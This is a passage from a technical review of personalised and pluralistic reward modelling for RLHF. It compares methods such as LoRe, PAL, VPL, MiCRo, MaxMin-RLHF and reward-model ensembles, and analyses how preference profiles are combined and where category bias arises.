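| Ideal margin for a single reward model | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| Average loss, single reward model | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Average loss, one reward model per group | 0.33 | 0.33 |

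Pooling the groups does not reduce accuracy on cooking. On medication, the single model predicts group 1's preferences correctly 90% of the time and group 2's only 10% of the time. If the two categories are equally common, its overall accuracy is still 78%. People agree less about medication, so the model's smaller margin there is not a category bias.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove a general version of this result. Suppose there are K groups, and each supplies at least a share ρ of the judgements on every prompt. Then the loss of any single Bradley-Terry model is at least

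2ρK · V + H,

where V measures how much the groups differ and H is an entropy term that doesn't depend on the reward model. A larger network or more data can't remove the first term. If V is the variance of the groups' preference probabilities, the formula gives an extra loss of at least 0.19 on medication, and the actual extra loss is 0.32. (The theorem as printed uses the groups' differences in reward. Those are 2.2 and −2.2 here, which would put the bound far above the actual loss, so the probabilities seem to be what the inequality needs.)

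"Irreducible" here is relative to a model that is told which group is choosing. The single model still predicts the overall 66% exactly, and no model can do better on this pair without information about the user. Learning two profiles therefore helps only if something also indicates which profile to use, with one exception. When there are three or more responses, the margin between A and C in a Bradley-Terry model must equal the sum of the margins from A to B and from B to C. The pooled choices of two groups usually break this rule, so a mixture of two models can fit them better even without information about who is choosing.

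Separate profiles don't settle prompt offsets either, since K profiles leave K offsets per prompt undetermined instead of one.

### Learning from known annotators

The simplest method builds every user's reward from the same few ingredients. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, train a network to output B basis rewards for each response and give each user i a set of weights:

r_i(x, y) = Σ_b w_ib · R_b(x, y).

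Each user's weights on the basis functions are non-negative and sum to 1. Suppose one basis function rewards detail and the other brevity. Response A scores 3 for detail and 1 for brevity, and response B scores 1 and 2. A user with weights of 0.8 for detail and 0.2 for brevity gives A a reward of 2.6 and B a reward of 1.2. With the weights reversed, B gets the higher reward, 1.8 to A's 1.4. Training fits the basis functions and all users' weights together, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For a new user, the system fits only that user's weights, using a few comparisons the user supplies.

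With non-negative weights, a user's profile can ignore what a basis function rewards but can't penalize it, even if the user dislikes it. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, allows negative weights for this reason, and cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to fit a new user. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies a similar idea inside the network by making each user's adjustment the product of one shared matrix and a small user-specific matrix.

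Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, represent a user's taste as a location. In the first version of their method, the reward is higher the closer a response lies to the user's ideal point:

r_i(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_i)‖², where a_i = Σ_k w_ik · p_k.

The function f places responses in a space that all users share. The points p_1 to p_K are prototypes, and each user's ideal point is a weighted average of them. In the second version, the ideal also depends on the prompt:

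r_i(x, y) = ⟨f(y), Σ_k w_ik · g_k(x)⟩.

Here each g_k maps a prompt to a prototype's ideal direction, and the reward measures how closely the response aligns with the user's combination of these directions. This keeps rewards between −1 and 1, which limits the size of any prompt offset but doesn't determine it.

A new PAL user also supplies a few comparisons to fit K weights. Chen and colleagues prove, for a linear version of the first model, that the number of comparisons each user must provide grows with K rather than with the much larger number of embedding dimensions, if there are enough users to learn the shared parts. However, the method can't represent anyone whose taste lies outside the range of the prototypes.

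Variational preference learning (VPL), from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, doesn't fit weights for new users at all. An encoder network reads several of a user's past comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden variable z, a list of numbers that summarises the user's preferences. The reward is

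r(x, y, z), with z drawn from q(z | user's comparisons).

Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss given z, plus a penalty that keeps q close to a standard distribution. In the main chatbot experiments, a new user would answer two to eight questions from a fixed survey, and the encoder would infer z from the answers.

Poddar and colleagues ran into the problem of undetermined rewards. Different values of z produced rewards on very different scales, which made it harder to train a policy for all users. They replaced the raw reward with the average probability of beating other options, which improved results in simulated robot tasks. A chatbot developer could do the same by comparing each response with others to the same prompt, but every prompt would then have an average score of 0.5. That would remove the offsets along with any real differences in quality between prompts.

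### Do the gains hold for real people?

Much of the evidence comes from simulated users. Chen and colleagues tested PAL on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, modified so that the majority of users always prefers the longer summary and the minority the shorter one. With ten comparisons from each new user, PAL predicted new users' choices with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 55.4% for a standard method with no personalisation. The best earlier personalised method did well on users it had trained on (91.1%) but no better than the standard method on new users. In another test, one simulated group preferred red-tinted images and the other blue-tinted images, and PAL scored 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model.

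PAL raised accuracy on real choices between images from 68.0% to 70.5%. But Chen and colleagues found that it beat the previous best model even with one prototype, so the improvement isn't evidence of separate profiles. They suspect the data contained little diversity because annotators were given strict instructions and a few people supplied much of it.

Bose and colleagues compared all three methods using the same underlying text features. The table shows accuracy for new users:

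| | PersonalLLM (simulated) | Reddit TL;DR (real) | PRISM (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from each new user | 9 | 50 | about 4 |
| Bradley-Terry | 86.4% | 64.3% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 86.5% | 62.7% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 63.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 93.3% | 66.7% | 71.0% |

VPL and PAL had no advantage over the ordinary model in any of these tests. LoRe did, but the simulated test suits it unusually well because each simulated user in PersonalLLM is a weighted combination of ten existing reward models, the structure LoRe assumes. On Reddit TL;DR, with choices from 40 real annotators, LoRe's gain was 2.4 points when each training user provided 150 comparisons and 6.2 points when each provided 100.

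PRISM contains conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. The ten-point gain on PRISM is the most impressive result and also the most puzzling, because four comparisons reveal so much about someone when 50 reveal so little on Reddit TL;DR. The single reward model may also have been weak. In *PEBS* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on everyone's pooled choices reached 64.0% on new PRISM users, although with a different split of the data.

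An independent comparison is less encouraging. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods, including VPL, on three datasets. On the real choices of the five most active Reddit TL;DR annotators, seven of the methods, including an ordinary reward model, performed about equally well. The eighth, which retrieved a user's past choices and showed them to a language model, did worse. These annotators disagreed on about 49% of pairs, yet each sided with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. The large gains came on the two synthetic datasets, one of which was built entirely from opposing preferences.

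### Minority users and content categories

Average accuracy can hide a reward model's failure on the pairs that users disagree about. Poddar and colleagues created a dataset called Pets, in which two simulated users agree about the best and worst of four animals but disagree about the order of the two in between. They tested reward models based on GPT-2, a small language model, on all the pairs and on the contested pairs alone.

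| | All pairs | Contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 94.9% | 63.3% |
| Distributional, Siththaranjan and colleagues' method | 95.0% | 70.6% |
| VPL | 100% | 100% |

As in the two-group example, the single model looks nearly perfect until someone separates the contested pairs. But the users are simulated and perfectly consistent, and ranking pets is a very easy task. In a harder test, the simulated users judged responses by either helpfulness or honesty, and Poddar and colleagues removed pairs on which the users agreed. VPL reached 74.8%, against 49.8% for Bradley-Terry. With four such users instead of two, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

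Dong and colleagues looked at a minority user in PersonalLLM whose choices matched the majority vote on only 33% of pairs. The ordinary reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, but training a separate reward model for each user succeeded. A shared model with a learned representation of each user had the best average accuracy, up to 6% above the separate models, but it recovered the minority user's preferences only partly. Choosing a method by average accuracy would therefore have favoured the shared model, even though the separate models served this user better.

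Their results by content category are more worrying. They took a reward model that had already learned about safety and reasoning, fine-tuned copies on individual users' choices, and tested the copies on RewardBench. Training on real Reddit TL;DR annotators changed little. Training on the synthetic users improved predictions of those users' choices but lowered performance on safety and reasoning by up to 20%. On safety pairs, this means a worse response tilt, for example towards harmful answers over refusals.

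### Clustering people before training

A more direct approach is to sort raters into groups and train a reward model for each. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated three groups of 20 raters, who preferred concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts.

The method needs a record of which choices came from the same rater, but it doesn't need group labels. It averages the text embeddings of the responses each rater preferred, adds their length as a feature, and sorts the raters into three clusters. The clusters matched the true groups only moderately well (0.44 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance).

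| Group | One reward model | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The overall gain is large, but the single model was a weak baseline because it was less accurate than chance. The paper calls Mode 1 the majority, although all three groups were the same size, and Mode 1 ended up with the lowest accuracy. The evidence for a smaller gap is limited because a quarter of the data, about 240 comparisons, was available for testing. That leaves roughly 80 comparisons per group and a standard error of five or six points on each group's accuracy.

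In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), the disparity between groups was smallest with about 20 clusters. With many more, each cluster had too little data and performance fell.

### Matching vote shares without identities

Some datasets record how many annotators preferred each response but not who they were. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can recover the true groups from such data. Suppose half of annotators prefer blunt answers to gentle ones, and half prefer long answers to short ones. The annotators who prefer blunt answers may be the same ones who prefer long answers, or the ones who prefer short answers, and the vote shares would be identical in both cases.

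Halpern and colleagues therefore aim only to reproduce the shares. Their system is a set of reward functions r_1 to r_k with weights α_1 to α_k that sum to 1. The share of the set that prefers response A to response B is

p̂(x, A, B) = Σ_j α_j · 1[r_j(x, A) > r_j(x, B)],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if this share equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If three of four annotators prefer A, for example, a set of four equally weighted functions should split three to one. Offsets cancel here too.

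In theory, a small set of reward functions is enough, because the number needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general unless P = NP. In practice, they add one reward model at a time. They train the first on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining error, and they readjust the weights after each addition.

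They trained sets of up to eight models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, Reddit TL;DR and PersonalLLM. The disagreement was between human annotators in the first three datasets and between reward models in PersonalLLM. On all four, sets of two to four models matched the vote shares on new prompts better than the best possible single deterministic reward, and the gains tapered off at about six models.

This baseline is easier to beat than it sounds, because a deterministic reward counts as predicting 100% for whichever response scores higher. When three of four annotators prefer A, even the best such reward has a squared error of 0.0625. A single Bradley-Terry model with a margin of 1.1 predicts about 75% and has almost no error. Unlike that single model, the set provides several distinct rankings, each of which can be used to train a separate chatbot. Halpern and colleagues confirmed that the models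 ranked new responses differently, but they didn't test whether any of the rankings belonged to a recognisable group of people.

### Mixtures that depend on the prompt

MiCRo also does without annotator identities. It trains K reward functions, or "heads", on top of a frozen reward model, along with a router that assigns weights to them according to the prompt. The predicted probability that people prefer A to B is

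Σ_k f_k(x) · σ(r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B)),

where f_k(x) is the weight of head k. An extra term in the loss encourages even weights, so that no single head takes over.

In the second stage, the router also receives context, such as an instruction stating what the user wants. For each comparison, a head's new target weight is its old weight multiplied by a power of the probability the head gave to the actual choice, rescaled so that the targets sum to 1. If two heads start with equal weights and gave the actual choice probabilities of 90% and 30%, a power of 1 produces targets of 0.75 and 0.25. The router then learns to predict these targets from the prompt and context, which took only 50 examples for each type of context.

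Shen and colleagues tested MiCRo on HelpSteer2 and on RPR, a dataset in which every comparison comes with a stated criterion. They created a separate comparison for each rated attribute, so the same response can win on one attribute and lose on another. The disagreement is therefore between attributes rather than between people, and a "user" is someone who cares about a single attribute. The table shows some of the RPR results. The static mixture has the same kind of heads as MiCRo, but their weights are fixed.

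| Attribute | Single reward model | Static mixture | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific rigour | 33.3% | 90.5% | 81.2% |
| Factual accuracy | 42.3% | 84.5% | 85.6% |
| Clarity | 47.2% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| Storytelling | 83.8% | 62.5% | 75.3% |
| Creativity | 68.1% | 63.9% | 62.9% |
| Average of all nine | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |

The single model had learned to prefer the *less* rigorous response two times out of three. MiCRo corrected this but did somewhat worse on storytelling and creativity. With fixed weights, it still achieved about three quarters of the average gain. On HelpSteer2, the average rose only from 76.3% to 78.3%. MiCRo's advantage also shrank after training on a large general collection of preference data not split by attribute, with MiCRo scoring 81.1% on RPR and a single model 80.0%.

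### Has the model separated people or categories?

A router that takes only the prompt as input can't distinguish two users who ask the same question. In the two-group example, it would give both groups the same weights on a medication prompt, and its accuracy would stay at 66%. But it can lower its loss by using one head for recipes and another for medication if people judge the two by different standards. The heads would then represent content categories, even if every annotator had the same preferences.

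This could create a new category bias. Suppose the router gives head 1 a weight of 0.9 on cooking prompts and 0.1 on medication prompts, and a developer uses the weighted sum of the heads' rewards as the final score. Adding 3 to all of head 1's rewards doesn't change the training loss, but it raises cooking scores by 2.7 and medication scores by 0.3. Cooking responses therefore gain 2.4 points relative to medication responses without being any better.

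Knowing who made each choice doesn't fully solve the problem, because people differ in what they ask about. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), PRISM users could discuss any topic, so a user's weights in LoRe could partly reflect their favourite subjects. This might help explain how four comparisons produced a ten-point gain, since a person's other conversations may well be about similar topics.

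Swapping profiles between users would test whether the profiles capture differences between people or only between categories. Researchers would fit each person's profile on some prompts in a category, then use it to predict that person's choices on other prompts in the same category. They would then repeat the predictions using the profile of a random other person who had judged the same prompts. If the profiles capture differences between people, accuracy should fall. In the two-group example, it would fall from 90% to about 56% on medication and stay at 90% on cooking. If the profiles capture only categories, accuracy should stay the same in every category.

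Researchers could also fit a profile to someone's choices about poems and use it to predict their choices about medication. Accurate predictions would suggest that the person's preferences are similar across topics, but inaccurate ones would be harder to interpret, because two people can agree about poems and still disagree about medication.

Both tests need many people to judge the same prompts, and the second also needs each person to judge several categories. The Community Alignment dataset, which *What do Reward Models Memorize?* also analyses, is a better starting point than PRISM because its users judged the same prompts. MiCRo's experiments can't settle the question because they use attributes in place of people throughout.

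## How should several profiles be combined into one reward?

A system that gives every user the same response needs one ranking of the candidate responses, even if its developers have learned several preference profiles. Training a single reward model on everyone's choices combines the profiles without anyone choosing how. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this an "implicit aggregation rule" and warns that it doesn't represent society's preferences if the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors. Developers who keep the profiles separate can choose the rule themselves, and that choice determines whose preferences prevail in each category of content.

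### Three rules on one example

Suppose three groups of equal size each have their own reward model. The table shows the rewards for two responses to a cooking prompt and two to a medication prompt.

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Mean | Minimum | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking: short recipe | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.67 | 0 | 2 |
| Cooking: detailed recipe | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.33 | 1 | 1 |
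| Medication: direct answer | 5 | 1 | −1 | 1.67 | −1 | 1 |
| Medication: referral to a doctor | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 2 |

The mean selects the detailed recipe and the direct answer. The minimum, which scores each response by its lowest reward from any group, selects the detailed recipe and the referral. A vote selects the short recipe and the referral. Group 3 is outnumbered on cooking but wins under the mean because it prefers the detailed recipe by 4 points, while the other groups prefer the short one by 1 point each. Group 1 wins on medication in the same way.

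These large margins probably do not deserve so much influence. In a Bradley-Terry model, a large margin means that a group makes the same choice consistently, and people can be very consistent about things that hardly matter to them. The mean therefore favours groups whose choices are easy to predict.

Adding 3 to both of Group 3's medication rewards is a prompt offset, so Group 3's reward model fits its choices exactly as well as before. The vote doesn't change. Under the mean, both medication responses gain 1 point, so the direct answer still wins, although they also gain a point relative to cooking responses in any pool that mixes the two. Under the minimum, the direct answer now scores 1 and the referral 0, so an arbitrary offset that no comparison can determine has changed the choice from the referral to the direct answer.

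### Raising the reward of the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the minimum to a whole policy instead of to single responses. Their objective is

max over policies π of: min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ reference model),

where the expectation covers all prompts and the policy's responses to them. The algorithm repeats two steps. It works out which group currently has the lowest average reward, and then it updates the policy to raise that group's reward. If nobody knows the groups in advance, the algorithm first learns them by assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retraining the reward models, and repeating.

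Because the minimum applies to averages, a group can get a low reward in one category and make up for it in another. Suppose the two prompts above are equally common and a policy always gives the same answer to each. A policy that gives the detailed recipe and the referral earns average rewards of 0.5, 2 and 3 from the three groups. One that gives the detailed recipe and the direct answer earns 3, 1.5 and 1.5. The second policy has the higher minimum, even though it gives Group 3 the medication answer it likes least.

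Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on users simulated by GPT-4, in three pairs of groups with conflicting tastes. They began with a single reward model. When the two groups in the first pair were the same size, it predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

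They then trained policies and measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the policy's response over the original model's. The table shows the lower of the two groups' win rates.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5% | 53.7% | 46.0% |
| Third | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

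MaxMin-RLHF looks far better than a single reward model trained on data where one group outnumbers the other ten to one. However, its own reward models seem to have learned from equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. That column shows gains of 1 to 6 points. The test used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points.

Equal groups also hide a weakness of the method, which is that a small group may supply too little data to train a reward model of its own. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, keep the max-min objective but let groups share what they have in common. The reward for group u is

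r_u(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), B · w_u⟩,

where φ(x, y) is a list of features from a language model, the matrix B combines them into a few shared traits, and w_u contains the group's weights on those traits. Everyone's comparisons help to fit B, so a group's own comparisons only have to determine a few weights. (LoRe uses the same structure for individual users.) In theory, the bound on the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the whole dataset's size instead of the group's. For a group that supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, that would make the bound about ten times smaller, if the two sets of comparisons cover similar ground.

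Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method with simulated groups on film reviews, maths problems and dialogue. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority wanted positive, fairly short ones. Both groups wanted correct answers to the maths problems, but the majority wanted them brief and the minority wanted elaborate step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the minority's average score on these two tasks. The last row comes from a policy trained on the groups' true rewards.

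| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Shared features clearly help a very small minority. On the maths problems, though, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data. By then, the minority probably had enough comparisons to train its own reward model, and the shared features had become a constraint.

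Both methods must compare the average rewards of different groups, but Bradley-Terry training does not determine those averages. If Group 3's reward model happens to score everything 3 points higher, Group 3 no longer looks worst off, and the algorithm selects another group. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy is the most random, which would avoid the problem. But the proof seems to need rewards that are already on a common level, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal policy.

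Using the minimum also ignores every group except the one with the lowest reward. *APPA* (2026) compromises by basing each group's weight on the rewards it has received so far. On multiple-choice questions, this improved the worst-off group's result by up to 28% over plain averaging, and in most cases kept overall alignment higher than the minimum did.

### Letting a jury vote

Voting avoids comparing rewards between groups. Freedman uses it in the jury stage of adaptive pluralistic alignment, a pipeline for keeping an AI system aligned with changing values. A language model writes a varied set of candidate responses. Each juror, a reward model fitted to one person, ranks all of them. A voting rule then picks the response that the system outputs.

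Freedman compared four rules. Plurality counts only first places. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and passes its votes to those jurors' next choices. The Borda count uses each juror's whole ranking, and Copeland's method picks the candidate that wins the most head-to-head contests. Freedman prefers instant runoff because language models often write near-duplicates, which don't split the vote under this rule.

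The experiment used simulated jurors whose moral values Freedman set by hand to resemble those of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Juries of 30 voted on three questions, with 200 random draws of each jury. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed centuries, this happened for only one of the three questions. On gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant runoff most often chose the response that 16th-century juries favoured, although on marriage it won fewer than half of the draws. The Borda count and Copeland's method most often chose the 20th-century favourite. The jurors are caricatures, but the results illustrate how much a voting rule can matter when people really disagree.

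Ballots record only the order of the responses, so a juror's prompt offsets and reward scale have no effect. A response tilt does change the order, so if most jurors rank refusals too high, refusals will win. A vote also produces no score that a developer could compare across prompts, which makes it unsuitable for filtering training data.

### Averaging reward models trained on the same preferences

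Ensembles also combine reward models, but averaging their scores is meant to cancel mistakes that individual models make. The models usually learn from the same preference data and differ only in details such as the random seed.

An ensemble of ten reward models takes about ten times as much compute to run as one model. WARM avoids this by averaging the models' weights, which leaves a single network. Ramé and colleagues explain that this works only if all the models start from the same pretrained network, since otherwise the average of two good sets of weights may be useless. They also found that averaging weights, unlike averaging scores, reduces the memorisation of wrong labels, because each training run memorises them differently. On summaries, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to an automatic measure of preference.

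Other methods, including WARP, average policies without changing the reward model. In *Rewarded soups*, Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) had earlier fine-tuned models on several rewards and interpolated the models' weights. This can blend different preferences in one chatbot, but any bias in a reward has already influenced the policy trained on it.

Some developers want an ensemble to be more cautious than the mean when its members disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that several of these rules are versions of one formula,

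combined reward = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average runs over the members and β is the weight of the KL penalty. A very large β gives the mean, and a very small one gives the minimum. If the members' scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β). The penalty applies even if the members disagree only about a prompt's offset, so it could lower every score in a category where their offsets vary a lot.

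### Why a shared error survives

How much does averaging help? Let e_k be the error of model k on a response, and suppose that each of K models has an error variance of σ² and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error ē contains K variances and K(K − 1) covariances:

Var(ē) = (1/K²) · [Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/K.

Adding models shrinks only the second term. If the errors are independent, five models reduce the variance to a fifth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models leave 60% of the variance and a hundred still leave 50.5%.

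Model k's error is e_k = c + u_k, where c is the part all the models share and u_k is the part specific to that model. Averaging K models gives an error of c plus the average of the u_k. That average shrinks towards zero as K grows, but c doesn't change. If every model scores refusals 2 points too high, their average does too.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues showed early on that this happens in practice. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. When they used the reward models to choose summaries, the average single model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. Ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and ensembles whose members also differed in pretraining reached 90%.

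But reinforcement learning still exploited errors that the members had in common. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists. After training, lists made up about half of the policy's responses, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. In a summarisation task, summaries from the policy trained with the ensemble doubled in length. The ensemble could not correct these response tilts because its members shared them.

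Eisenstein and colleagues also noticed that prompt offsets make the minimum and the median of an ensemble meaningless, as the medication example illustrates. They added a small penalty that pushes the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. This gives the ensemble members a common baseline but, like InternLM2's penalty, evens out differences that reflect real quality.

A theory from August 2026 treats offsets and shared response errors separately. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each model's score as

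r_k(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_k(x) + e_k(x, y),

where q is the true quality, b_k(x) is a prompt offset and e_k(x, y) is an error that depends on the response. The average offset makes all the scores for a prompt too high or too low, but it cancels when a developer picks the best of N responses to that prompt. The average response error doesn't cancel. If its distribution has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the expected loss in quality from picking the top-scoring response is at most 2√(2v log N). A larger search therefore gives shared errors more room to do harm.

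Disagreement between the models can't reveal an error they all share. If five reward models all score a refusal 2 points above a careful answer, the refusal may be better, or all five may have the same bias. The scores would be identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these cases apart requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

Their experiments suggest that real reward models share a lot of error. In one audit, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another, five models scored 32 attempts at each of 120 maths problems. Choosing the attempt with the highest average score gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single model did on average. No other rule they tried, including taking the minimum score, clearly beat the mean. This test is limited because the model that wrote the attempts solved only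 about 3% of the problems.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about trained policies. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the policy that the average of all possible training runs would produce. If that average is biased, a larger ensemble only reproduces the bias more reliably.

Averaging reward models reduces category bias only where their biases offset one another. If three models all score responses about medication 3 points too low, so does their average. Biases of −3, +1 and +2 cancel, but biases of −3, −2 and −1 still average −2, even though they differ.

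Reward models trained on the same data are unlikely to err in opposite directions. Ramé and colleagues concede that WARM doesn't completely remove "biases inherent in the preference data" (quoted by Montti in Search Engine Journal). Even separately developed models can share a bias. All 17 released models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, so no weighted average of their scores could remove that difference. Reward models for different groups of people may well have more varied biases, but those biases won't necessarily cancel out.

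### The case for not combining profiles

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that developers shouldn't look for a better rule for combining preferences, because any combined reward serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% want caveats, a model trained on the combined preferences will be direct with everyone. Someone who wants caveats and is also in the minority on formality and level of detail gets a chatbot that is wrong for them in all three ways. Gârbacea argues that personalisation would help these users without making the chatbot worse for anyone else, citing gains of 15% to 30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised writing and other tasks.

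This is convincing for matters of style, but less so where a user's preferences are themselves biased. Suppose someone always picks the most reassuring answer about their symptoms. A personal reward model will learn to score reassurance above accuracy, and the chatbot's answers may then strengthen the user's belief that nothing is wrong. The response tilt would be worse for this user than under a combined reward, because no one else's choices would offset it. Dong and colleagues found that training on individual simulated users could lower performance on safety and reasoning by up to 20%, which suggests that the harm can be large.

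Gârbacea takes this risk seriously, along with the related risks that users become locked into their current values or that a system learns to manipulate them. But the paper argues that combining preferences is risky too, citing a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. It proposes "bounded personalization", in which tone, length and technical level adapt to the user, while factual accuracy and protections for other people stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall in between and need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them.

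Personalisation can't settle decisions that have a single outcome for many people. Freedman's examples include moderating an online community and allocating donated organs or food. A moderator who hid a post only from the members who dislike it would be giving up common rules, and an organ can go to only one patient. Someone also has to decide which behaviours a personalised chatbot may adapt and which must stay the same for everyone. Gârbacea would leave this to transparent deliberation that people can contest, and when the participants disagree, they will need a rule for combining their preferences.

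## Can category bias be corrected directly?

Developers can correct a response tilt directly if they know which kind of response the reward model favours, and several methods from 2026 do this with some success. Prompt offsets are much harder to correct, because most of the direct methods compare rewards for responses to the same prompt, and the offset cancels in that comparison. This includes the method of Ouyang and colleagues, who named category bias as a problem and proposed two training losses to reduce it.

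### Margins as a shared resource

Ouyang and colleagues borrow from the theory of resource allocation, which asks how to divide something like network capacity among users. The aim is a high total benefit, or utility, with a reasonably even division. In their version, each preference pair is a user, and its allocation is its margin:

a_i = r(x_i, y_w) − r(x_i, y_l).

The utility is the average of log σ(a_i), which is the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed. Fairness comes from Jain's index, which Jain and Chiu, in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, introduced in 1984 for shared computer systems:

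J(a) = (Σ a_i)² / (n · Σ a_i²).

The index is 1 if everyone gets the same amount and 1/n if one user gets everything. Jain and Chiu interpret an index of 0.10 as unfairness to 90% of users. The table shows the index for five sets of four margins:

| Margins | (Σ a_i)² | n · Σ a_i² | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16 | 16 | 1.00 |
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 16 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 64 | 0.25 |
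| 3, 3, −1, −1 | 16 | 80 | 0.20 |
| −1, −1, −1, −1 | 16 | 16 | 1.00 |

The last two rows show a problem with applying the index to margins. An allocation of network capacity can't be negative, and Ouyang and colleagues define their fairness function only for positive allocations. But a margin is negative whenever the reward model ranks a pair in the wrong order, which their ordinary model did for about 26% of pairs. With negative margins, the index can fall below its supposed minimum of 1/n. It also gives a perfect score to a model that gets every pair wrong by the same amount.

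The fairness function in the two losses is F(a) = n · J(a). The additive loss, which they call fairness regularisation, is

−(1/n) Σ log σ(a_i) − α · F(a), with α = 0.1.

The multiplicative loss, or fairness coefficient, is

−(1/n) Σ log σ(a_i) · F(a)^γ, with γ = 0.5.

To see what each loss favours, compare two pairs of margins that have the same Bradley-Terry loss:

| Margins | Bradley-Terry loss | Jain's index | Additive loss | Multiplicative loss, γ = 0.5 | Multiplicative loss, γ = −0.5 |
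|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 2 and 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

The additive loss is lower for the equal margins, as intended, but the multiplicative loss is lower for the unequal ones. The utility is a logarithm of a probability, so it is always negative, and multiplying it by a larger fairness score makes it more negative, which raises the loss. A negative exponent γ would fix this, but Ouyang and colleagues report only values between 0 and 1.5. Either their code differs from the printed formula, or they trained their second "fair" reward model to make margins less equal.

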